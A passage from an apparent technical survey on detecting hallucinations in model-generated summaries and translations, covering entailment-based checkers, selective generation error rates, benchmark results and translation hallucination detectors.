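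Developers can then choose a rule to suit the use. A summary of a patient's record should probably contain nothing from outside the record, so both kinds of neutral sentence would count as errors. A news summary might allow out-dependent sentences, but this makes labelling slower because someone has to look up the outside facts. Ding and colleagues' annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every sentence they labelled out-dependent.

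With retrieved evidence, a neutral result can also reflect a weak search or a vague claim. In Song and colleagues' data, annotators could not confirm a claim that a journal had published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, because the claim did not specify which review. Song and colleagues grouped inconclusive and contradicted claims as "unsupported", so an error rate based on this label counts some true claims as errors. The rate is best read as the share of claims that nobody could confirm.

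Chen and Eger found that, for summaries checked against their source, scoring by absence of contradiction matched human ratings better than their other formulas. This result shows how to get a useful score from the NLI models of the time, not that unsupported additions are correct. Those models may have labelled many supported sentences neutral when the premise was a long article.

### How length changes the label

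A one-sentence answer can be right or wrong as a whole. Suppose instead that a text makes 25 claims, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 25 are correct is

0.98^25 ≈ 0.60.

If one error makes a whole text wrong, 40% of these texts are wrong. Even a system with a perfect selection score could then return no more than 64% of the texts if at most 5% of the returned texts may be wrong. Without selection, each claim would have to be 99.8% reliable for 95% of the texts to be free of errors.

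In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. With the same 2% error rate per claim, the share of flawless texts could be as low as 50%, if no text had more than one error, or as high as 98%, if every claim was wrong in the texts that had errors. Developers therefore have to measure the error rate for whole texts because they can't calculate it from the rate for claims. In the discharge summaries that Bedi and colleagues studied, written by an open model from 2024, 8.5% of sentences were unsupported. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of the 36-sentence summaries would have no unsupported sentences.

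An alternative is to accept a text if a large enough share of its claims is correct. This is more lenient, but a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong weekday. Bedi and colleagues use both approaches. For hallucinations, a document fails if the system leaves one unsupported sentence unflagged. For omissions, they measure the fraction that the system missed, because missing one sentence from a long record shouldn't make the whole document a failure. They also flag doubtful sentences individually, so that a single uncertain claim doesn't lead to the whole summary being withheld.

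The share of supported claims also depends on how one divides the text. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim and require support for every part of it, so if a model wrote 1995, the whole claim would be unsupported. Someone who split the sentence into three claims, about the founder, the year and the place, would mark two of the three as correct. Percentages from papers that divide texts differently are therefore hard to compare.

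Scoring an output by its share of correct claims also rewards saying very little. To counter this, Song and colleagues combine precision P, the share of claims that are supported, with a recall term R, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. K is the median number of claims models make in that kind of text. The final score is 2PR/(P + R), and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a version of it to evaluate long answers.

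F1@K is a reasonable way to compare models, but a poor definition of "correct" for a system meant to limit errors. With K, the target number of supported claims, set to 20, a text with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.60, while a text with 15 out of 20 scores 0.75, even though it has five unsupported claims instead of one. For selective generation, it seems better to set the limit on unsupported claims first and measure completeness separately.

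### A precedent from code

For code, Jeong and colleagues replaced textual entailment with a test-based relation, α-code entailment. A generated program ŷ is correct if

P(ŷ(u) = v) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is a random test input, v is the output that a correct program gives for it, and α is the share of tests that the program may fail. Since nobody can run every possible test, the method runs a sample and computes a lower bound on the true pass rate. With the default settings (α = 0.35 and a 5% chance of error), seven passes out of seven are enough, because a program with a true pass rate of 65% would manage that less than 5% of the time.

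This solves the problem that summary A illustrated, because one known solution can provide tests that any program with the same behaviour will pass. No method works as well for summaries, because two good summaries can differ in content as well as wording.

Jeong and colleagues check only one direction, so a program may do more than the known solution as long as it does everything the solution does. The same tolerance of additions accepted the £4 million library. Extra features are often harmless in a program, but a fact added to a summary may be invented.

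The choice of α also affects how many programs count as correct. On one set of problems, 48.3% of GPT-4o's programs passed every test, including the automatically generated ones. The share counted as correct rose to 52.6% when programs could fail up to 10% of the tests, and to 57.7% when they could fail up to 30%. One program that counted as correct at 30% used simplified logic to predict the winner of a table-tennis tournament and gave wrong answers in some unusual cases. Developers face the same choice when they set the share of a summary's claims that must be supported, and few readers would accept a summary with a third of its claims unsupported.

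### Text that is neither true nor false

Entailment applies only to statements that can be true or false, and a story, a piece of advice or an opinion may contain few of them. Song and colleagues extract only claims that someone could verify. GPT-4's biographies and similar factual texts contained about two such claims per sentence, while its stories contained 0.03 per sentence, or about one in a 34-sentence story.

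Whether a text with no verifiable claims counts as correct depends on an arbitrary convention. If a text is correct when it contains no unsupported claims, a short story with no verifiable claims is always correct. Under Song and colleagues' formula, a text with no supported claims scores 0, so the same story gets the lowest possible score. Ding and colleagues label sentences such as "Would you like to learn more?" separately and exclude them when evaluating checkers. That works for an occasional sentence in a summary, but it would exclude almost all of a short story.

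Advice usually combines factual claims with recommendations. "Take this medicine with food, because it can upset an empty stomach" makes a claim about the medicine's effect that one can check against evidence. Whether the recommendation is right also depends on the patient and what the patient cares about, and there may be no source that entails the recommendation. A checker that covers only the factual claims can pass advice that is bad for its recipient.

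For fiction, the rule on neutral sentences has to be reversed so that they are acceptable, because a story is supposed to add things that its prompt doesn't entail. Checking for contradictions then becomes a sensible test. With the earlier chapters as the premise, it could catch a character who dies in chapter two and returns without explanation in chapter five. The story's quality would still need a different kind of judgement.

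## Checking a summary against its source

A summary is faithful if its source entails it, so an automatic checker has to compare a short text with a much longer one. A selective generator can use the checker's score to decide whether to return a summary. During calibration, a checker can also supply pseudo-labels for summaries without human labels. In this section, a hallucination is anything in a summary that the source does not support, even if it is true.

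### Turning many comparisons into one score

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences, or into shorter claims.
2. Split the source into passages, or search it for the passages most relevant to each sentence.
3. Score how strongly each passage supports each summary sentence, usually with an NLI model.
4. Keep the best score for each sentence, since one supporting passage is enough.
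5. Combine the sentence scores into one number for the whole summary.

Here is the Norbridge council article again, with a fourth sentence added. The columns are the three sentences of a summary, and the numbers stand for an NLI model's entailment probabilities. Both the summary and the numbers are invented.

| Source passage | "The council voted to replace the Bridge Street car park with a library." | "The library on the Bridge Street site will open in 2028." | "The library will cost £4 million." |
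|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Norbridge council voted by seven to four on Tuesday to close the Bridge Street car park and build a library there. | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2. The library is due to open in 2028. | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 3. A petition against the closure had gathered 1,200 signatures. | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4. Opponents say the town centre will lose 90 parking spaces. | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
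| **Best passage** | **0.97** | **0.38** | **0.03** |

The mean of the best scores is 0.46 and the minimum is 0.03. The invented price correctly gets a low score. The article supports the second sentence, but that sentence also scores badly because the site is in passage 1 and the date is in passage 2. If the checker joined those passages, the sentence's score might rise to 0.95, which would raise the mean to 0.65 and leave the minimum at 0.03.

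The mean can hide a single bad sentence in a long summary. A summary with nine sentences at 0.97 and one at 0.03 has a mean of 0.88, higher than a faithful summary whose sentences all score 0.85. The minimum ranks these two summaries correctly, but a single mistake by the NLI model can give a good summary a low score, and such a mistake is more likely in a long summary.

### Why whole documents are difficult

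A check that uses the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis can miss an unsupported sentence, though it is simpler than comparing individual sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example in *SummaC*. An NLI model put the probability that an article entailed its three-sentence summary at 0.91. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and nothing in the article supported the third.

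They then tested several ways of splitting the texts, using six datasets of labelled news summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. One NLI model was trained on MNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset.

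| Source split into | Summary split into | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole text) | Nothing (whole text) | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Nothing (whole text) | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the source and the summary into sentences added 14 points for the first model and nothing for the second. Poor performance on whole documents therefore comes largely from the training data. Models trained only on short premises perform poorly on long ones, and better data can remove most of the difference, at least for news articles of ordinary length.

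Taking the best passage also makes errors more likely as the source gets longer. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a falsely high score, an unsupported sentence would have a 63% chance of getting at least one when compared with a 100-sentence article. Laban and colleagues' second version of SummaC reduces this risk by using all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

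Neither version can combine facts from separate source sentences. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example based on the transcript of a discussion about airlines. A summary said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert had said, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". The expert disagreed only about labour, and a checker has to read both speakers' remarks together to find the error.

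AlignScore, another trained checker, compares the summary with longer passages of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or word-pieces) and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores across the summary. Chunks of this length usually keep neighbouring facts together. AlignScore's model was trained on seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and fact verification.

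Tang and colleagues instead created training examples that can't be solved from one sentence:

1. Take a claim and have a language model list the separate facts in it.
2. For each fact, have GPT-4 write two sentences that establish the fact only when combined.
3. Have GPT-4 write a document containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. Leave out one sentence and write the document again. If the rest no longer establishes the fact, this version is an example of an unsupported claim.

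The two documents are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a model can't learn to accept a claim just because its topic matches the document's. Together with a similar method that starts from real documents, this produced 14,000 training examples, compared with the 4.7 million used for AlignScore.

To test the result, Tang and colleagues assembled LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. The largest version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. These models and prices are from 2024, but a gap this large explains why small checkers remain attractive for systems that check every output.

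### Small checkers on answers and on summaries

Checkers that work on short answers can fail almost completely on summaries. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, June 2026) benchmarked four small detectors that run on a laptop. Three measured how similar an output was to its source, in words or in meaning, and the fourth was an NLI model. The paper also tested a weighted average of the NLI score and one of the similarity scores. The test data came from HaluEval, whose makers had prompted ChatGPT to write plausible but wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries.

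The weighted average did best on all three tasks, with an AUROC of 0.873 on question answering, 0.749 on dialogue and 0.574 on summaries, which is barely better than guessing. One detector looked useful on F1, another common measure, only because it labelled nearly every summary as hallucinated.

The main problem was truncation. The NLI model received the first 800 characters of each source, and the median article had 3,458. Faujdar and Kadvani kept the same model and changed only what it received:

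| Source text given to the NLI model | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Chunks of 800 characters, minimum over summary sentences | 0.633 |
| Chunks of 800 characters, mean over summary sentences | 0.683 |

More text helped until the input exceeded the model's configured limit of 512 tokens. Beyond that, the scores got worse without any error message. Scoring each summary sentence against every chunk avoided the limit and recovered almost 12 points, but it took about 20 times as many NLI calls. The single-pass version scored 2,000 summaries in about nine minutes on the laptop, so the chunked version would probably need about three hours.

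The mean sentence score worked better than the minimum here, even though one unsupported sentence is enough to make a summary unfaithful. The NLI scores were probably too noisy to rely on the lowest one. Faujdar and Kadvani checked at most six sentences per summary, so this result may not hold for longer summaries, where a single error lowers the mean less.

Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found a similar gap on HaluEval with HHEM, a small trained checker from the company Vectara. HHEM correctly classified 76.9% of answers and 55.8% of summaries. It gave each summary one overall score, and the many correct sentences kept that score high, so it caught only 32% of the hallucinated summaries. Checking shorter segments against passages retrieved from the source, and failing a summary if any segment scored low, raised that share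 to 54% but lowered the share of faithful summaries that passed from 79% to 69%.

### What abstention gains for a checker

A checker can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) cuts the source and the output into 320-token windows and scores the pairs with two NLI models. A simple classifier then combines the highest and average scores with features such as the output's length and its word overlap with the source. Finally, *HALT-RAG* calibrates the classifier's probabilities so that about 70% of the outputs given a probability of 0.7 are hallucinated.

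The table shows their results on HaluEval. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the checker flagged. In the last two columns, the checker gives no verdict on roughly the least certain tenth of outputs.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Verdicts given when abstaining | Precision when abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 98.4% | 97.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
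| Dialogue | 70.6% | 77.6% | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| Summarisation | 71.2% | 85.1% | 89.4% | 79.8% |

Letting the checker abstain raised its precision on summaries by 8.6 points. However, Goswami and Kurra's F1 score for this setting implies that recall fell to about 77%, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer hallucinations. In a selective generator, the lost recall matters more than the gained precision, because users see whatever the checker fails to flag. The system also needs a rule for outputs on which the checker abstains, such as withholding them or sending them to a person.

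The false discovery rate is the share of returned outputs that are hallucinated, whereas precision is measured on the outputs that the checker flags. Half of the HaluEval summaries were hallucinated, and without abstention the checker flagged 85% of those and 34% of the faithful ones. A system that returned only unflagged summaries would therefore have a coverage of 40%, and 18% of the summaries it returned would be hallucinated.

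These figures depend on how often the summariser hallucinates. If only 10% of its summaries contained hallucinations, and the checker caught the same share of those and wrongly flagged the same share of faithful summaries as before, coverage would be 61% and the false discovery rate 2.5%, but nearly four out of five withheld summaries would be faithful. A weak checker can therefore achieve a low error rate on a good summariser's output while greatly reducing coverage.

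The near-perfect result on question answering also calls for some caution. Faujdar and Kadvani noticed that correct answers in HaluEval are often a name or a number, while fabricated ones can be full sentences. A classifier that uses output length could learn this pattern without checking any facts.

Entailment can also be combined with other signals, such as agreement between several sampled summaries. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) adds a measure of how much of the summarising model's attention falls on the source.

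### Trained checkers and large-model judges

A large language model can do the same job if it is given the source and the summary and asked for a verdict. The better approach depends on the benchmark. On LLM-AggreFact, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked first when the leaderboard already included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Bespoke Labs, which made the model, reports an accuracy of 77.4% in *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

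Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared checkers on four datasets of summaries and found that the large models scored highest. One dataset, FaithBench, has ten summaries by different language models for each of 75 articles. Its makers deliberately made it hard by choosing articles on which earlier checkers had disagreed. The table shows balanced accuracy. In the whole-summary columns, each large model's score comes from the better of two prompts.

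| Checker | Parameters | Average, whole summary | Average, claim by claim | FaithBench, whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 355 million | 58.3% | 65.2% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| HHEM 2.1 (open version) | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 74.4% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
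| GPT-4o | not public | 77.4% | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | not public | 76.2% | 72.1% | 63.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was within four points of the best judge on average, but on FaithBench it was little better than guessing. FaithBench may be a little unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, which helped to select its articles. Newer judges have long since replaced the ones in this comparison and are probably better.

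Splitting summaries into claims helped the smallest checkers and hurt the larger ones. Small checkers have trouble with several facts at once, so shorter claims suit them. But each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and each summary has ten, it will reject 26% of fully faithful summaries. The judges also used a different prompt for claims, which may account for part of their drop.

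Tang and colleagues tested splitting on LLM-AggreFact, where the texts were already single sentences. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered the largest MiniCheck's by 1.4, and it required two to four times as much computation. With a capable checker, splitting is probably worth the extra computation only when the system needs to identify which claim is wrong.

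Judges improve a lot when given human labels for similar cases. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. With nine such examples, o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench, up from 68.8% with its best ordinary prompt for that dataset. This suits a leaderboard, which reuses the same articles, but it would not help with a document that a user has just uploaded, because nobody has labelled summaries of it.

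### How often recent models hallucinate in summaries

The largest running comparison is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. In its current version, models summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only the information in each article. A commercial version of HHEM then scores the summaries. When Vectara introduced this version of the leaderboard, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

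Later models had similar rates. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog post quoting the leaderboard as of May 2026, lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. All of these models predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

An automatic checker produced these rates, so they include its mistakes. If a checker catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 8% of faithful ones, a model that hallucinates in 5% of its summaries will get a rate of 11%, and a model that never hallucinates will get 8%. These mistakes can also change how models rank. Tamber and colleagues compared the order of ten models on the earlier leaderboard, which used the open version of HHEM, with their order according to human labels. The leaderboard had 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with six for FaithJudge.

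Human error counts support the finding that stronger models don't necessarily hallucinate less in summaries. In Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues' *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), clinicians marked every unsupported or contradicted detail in summaries of hospital notes, without knowing which model had written each summary. They found 36 in GPT-5's summaries and 29 in those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. GPT-5's summaries were also rated more relevant, and the small model may have avoided some errors by including less of what mattered.

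Training the small model on summaries written by clinicians improved its fluency but almost doubled its count, to 57. Human-written summaries often contain facts that are not in the source, as Maynez and colleagues found with BBC summaries, and a model that imitates them may learn to add details too.

### Correct inferences and missing context

True details that the source lacks, like "Ryugu" in the first section, are difficult for FaithJudge as well. FaithBench's annotators labelled such content "benign" if general knowledge supported it. FaithJudge sorted the summaries as follows:

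| Human label | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted hallucination | 74 | 322 |

The judge flagged 40% of the benign summaries, so it is unreliable whether or not a developer allows additions of this kind. It would withhold many acceptable summaries if they are allowed and let the other 60% through if they are forbidden. When Tamber and colleagues let the judge use "benign" as a third label, it applied the label to only 10 of these 84 summaries. The human annotators also agreed less about benign and questionable content than about the rest. These borderline cases may inflate hallucination rates for models that draw more inferences from the text, and Vectara's prompt tells models not to infer.

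Splitting a summary into sentences can also remove context that a sentence needs. Suppose a summary says, "The mayor opposed the plan. She resigned in March." The source says that the treasurer, also a woman, resigned in March. A checker that sees only the second sentence passes it because it matches the source, but in the summary "she" refers to the mayor. Relative dates cause the same problem. The date in "It closed two years later" can't be checked without the year in the sentence before.

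The usual remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it can stand alone, with names instead of pronouns and full dates. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven datasets, where it changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences. None of the checkers became more accurate on average, and several became slightly worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that checkers can often infer the missing context when the claim and the document are clearly about the same thing. Such inferences would be less reliable in a long source with many people and dates. Rewriting can also introduce errors if the model picks the wrong name.

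Splitting the source into windows causes a similar loss. Goswami and Kurra's windows don't overlap, so the checker can't detect an inconsistency that depends on text from both sides of a boundary. Overlapping windows would help with neighbouring sentences, but not with facts that are pages apart. LLM-AggreFact doesn't test that case because its claims don't require widely separated evidence.

### Errors made for testing

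Real hallucinations are expensive to label, so researchers often create artificial ones, but a checker that detects these may miss real errors. Laban and colleagues tested a classifier trained on summaries that simple rules had corrupted, for instance by negating a sentence. Its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on real summaries collected by the team that had made its training data, but only 57.6% and 59.4% on two other sets of real summaries.

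Artificial examples can still be useful for training. The second version of SummaC was trained on the same corrupted summaries and did well on most of the datasets, probably because it had only 50 weights to learn and relied on the NLI model to interpret the text. MiniCheck's training examples were also artificial, but their errors were much closer to those that language models make.

Artificial errors are riskier as test data, because the results don't show how the checker handles real ones. Faujdar and Kadvani used only HaluEval, as did Goswami and Kurra, so their figures for summaries may not apply to a current model's mistakes. Real errors also go out of date. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison, Bespoke MiniCheck scored 79.9% on summaries by models from before ChatGPT and 55.7% on FaithBench. FaithBench's selection of articles explains part of this drop, but newer models probably also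 make subtler mistakes. A developer should therefore test a checker on labelled summaries from the model whose summaries it will check.

### Omissions

None of these checkers penalises a summary for leaving something out. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinations entirely by copying the article.

Some older methods generate questions from the summary and check whether the source gives the same answers, which reveals unsupported content. They can also generate questions from the source and check whether the summary answers them, which reveals gaps. Laban and colleagues tested QuestEval, which does both. It was the best of the methods without NLI at detecting unfaithful summaries, scoring 69.4%, but it processed only 23 documents per minute, compared with over 400 for SummaC. They did not measure how well it found omissions.

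An NLI model can also run in reverse, with the summary as the premise and each source passage as the hypothesis. For the Norbridge summary, this would show that the petition and the lost parking spaces are missing, but not whether either was important enough to include.

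## Checking a translation against its source

A translation checker has to look for omissions as well as additions. It also has to compare texts in two languages, which most checkers built for English summaries can't do. Much of the research on this problem used dedicated translation models, and large language models have since introduced new kinds of mistakes.

### Hallucination and mistranslation

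Translation researchers use "hallucination" more narrowly than summarisation researchers do. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) reserves the word for output that is detached from its source, and distinguishes three types. Its examples come from a German-English model.

| Type | Meaning of the German source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
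| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm. | A sentence about a hotel in central Stockholm |
| Oscillatory (repeating) | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia. | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

Under this definition, a wrong name or date is an ordinary mistranslation, because the model was still translating the right part of the source. Omissions are also a separate category.

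In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a test to tell mistranslated words from hallucinated ones. A wrong word is a mistranslation if it belongs to the same general category as some word in the source, is connected to it in meaning, or could plausibly have come from it. Otherwise it is a hallucination. HalOmi also marks omissions. It grades both hallucinations and omissions by length (one or two words, at least three, or nearly the whole sentence), so a missing "not" gets the mildest grade.

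These definitions suit research on why models stop following the source. For example, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce both detached and repeating output. But the definitions are too narrow for selective generation. Under them, "platform 5" instead of "platform 3" is only a mistranslation, though it could still make someone miss a train. If the label "wrong" covered only hallucinations, a system could meet its error limit while returning many such translations.

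### How the detectors work

The cheapest score is the translation model's confidence in its own words. The sequence log-probability is the average

(1/L) Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x),

where x is the source, yₖ is the k-th word or word-piece of the translation, and L is the translation's length. Three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give (−0.11 − 0.22 − 1.20)/3 = −0.51. Dividing by L removes the penalty for length, but rare words can still lower the score of a good translation. In HalOmi, "Kemet." correctly stayed "Kemet." in Spanish and scored −2.76. The interjection "Oh" became a Spanish question meaning "Why don't you do it?", which scored −2.18.

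A second approach compares the meanings of the source and the translation, using an embedding model that turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, whatever their language. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. LaBSE, the embedding model that most of these studies use, was trained to pick a sentence's true translation out from among wrong ones.

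Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tried entailment across languages. They took an NLI model trained on examples in 15 languages and multiplied two probabilities:

score = P(source entails translation) × P(translation entails source).

Either an addition or an omission brings the product close to 0.

Learned quality estimation predicts how a person would rate a translation. COMET-QE, for instance, was trained on translations with human ratings and needs only the source and the translation. The related metric COMET also needs a reference translation, so a system can't use it on a new text that doesn't have one.

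The last approach uses the translation model's internal attention weights. For each word the model writes, its cross-attention distributes a total weight of 1 over the source tokens. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, average these weights over the translation to measure how much attention each source token received. In a detached translation, most of the weight often falls on a few uninformative tokens, such as the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

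Optimal transport measures how far apart two distributions are by the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving weight. The simpler of two versions compares the average attention π with an even spread over the n source tokens. If every move costs the same, the distance is

½ Σ |πᵢ − 1/n|.

With four tokens, attention of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 gives ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6, and an even spread gives 0. The other version compares π with the attention in good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. Each distance is larger when attention has to move further along the sentence to match. The combined detector needs no labelled hallucinations, and uses the first distance if it is extreme and the second otherwise. *OTTAWA* (2024) also uses optimal transport, but to match the words of the source and the translation directly.

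### A wrong platform number

Take again the German sentence about the train that leaves at eight from platform 3. The scores in this table are invented.

| Translation | Similarity | Source entails translation | Translation entails source | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at eight from platform 3. | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| The train leaves at eight from platform 5. | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
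| The train leaves at eight. | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The train leaves at eight from platform 3 and is full. | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| The staff were very friendly and helpful. | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A similarity threshold of 0.80 removes only the last translation. The sentence with the wrong platform is still about a train leaving at eight, so its vector hardly changes. Entailment between that sentence and the source fails in both directions, because a train can't leave from platform 3 and platform 5 at once. The two entailment probabilities also show what kind of fault a translation has, and multiplying them together loses that information.

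Real detectors have the same weakness. Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE missed most translation errors other than hallucinations, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that COMET-type models penalise wrong numbers and names too lightly. A similarity score is therefore good at finding translations about the wrong subject, but a system that must get doses or prices right also needs an entailment check or a separate comparison of the numbers.

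### Tests on a German-English model

Natural hallucinations are rare, so earlier researchers often provoked them, for example by corrupting the input. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins instead trained an ordinary German-English model on news data and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences it had not seen. They picked 3,415 translations, mostly ones that at least one of ten detection methods had flagged, and professional translators labelled them. Even in this selection, 60% were correct, 31% had lesser errors, and 9% were hallucinations.

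Log-probability was the best detector that needed no reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which used one. COMET-QE missed almost all the fully detached translations, probably because its training data contained too few translations that bad.

Dale and colleagues then tested more detectors on the same data. The precision figures are for the threshold at which each detector catches 90% of the hallucinations.

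| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 |

Source contribution estimates how much each predicted word depends on the source rather than on the words already written. It works well when the whole translation is detached from the source, but because it averages over all words, a partly detached translation can look normal.

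These precisions are low for a system that withholds whatever it flags. To catch 90% of the hallucinations in this dataset, it would have to withhold about 33% of all translations if it used LaBSE and 61% if it used log-probability. It would withhold a smaller share of ordinary output, which contains far fewer suspicious translations. The figures also slightly understate how useful entailment is, because many of the translations it flagged were incomplete. These count as false alarms here, but a selective generator should withhold them.

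Entailment scores cluster near 0 and 1. This separates detached translations from correct ones but leaves few intermediate values, so moving the threshold gives little control over coverage. LaBSE was the only detector whose scores clearly ranked full hallucinations below partial ones, and partial ones below all other translations.

No detector was best for every type. The next table gives the AUROC that Guerreiro and colleagues measured for each type on the same translations. CometKiwi is a newer quality estimator whose training data included some hallucinations.

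| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Attention and optimal transport | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
| CometKiwi | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |

LaBSE did worse on repetition, probably because a translation that repeats a phrase from the source can still have much the same embedding as the source. CometKiwi did best there, since human raters mark repetition down heavily.

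The full detachment category may be less varied than it appears. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found the sentence about friendly staff 104 times in 380 hallucinated examples from this dataset. A detector that recognises this one output will score well on that category.

Many hallucinations disappear if the model translates the sentence again. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 translations with low log-probability and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the model. They kept the alternative that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. COMET-QE detected terrible translations poorly but was good at choosing the best of several candidates. A system could therefore retranslate a sentence before abstaining.

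### Languages with little data

Most of these conclusions came from one language pair, and HalOmi showed that several don't hold for other pairs. It covers 18 translation directions: English to and from five languages with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish), English to and from three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and Spanish to and from Yoruba. Dale and colleagues generated translations with the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model, and selected mainly suspicious ones. Professional translators then marked the hallucinated and omitted words in 2,865 examples.

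The table shows how well each detector ranked translations by the severity of their hallucinations and omissions together, on the same scale as AUROC.

| Detector | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Attention and optimal transport | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |

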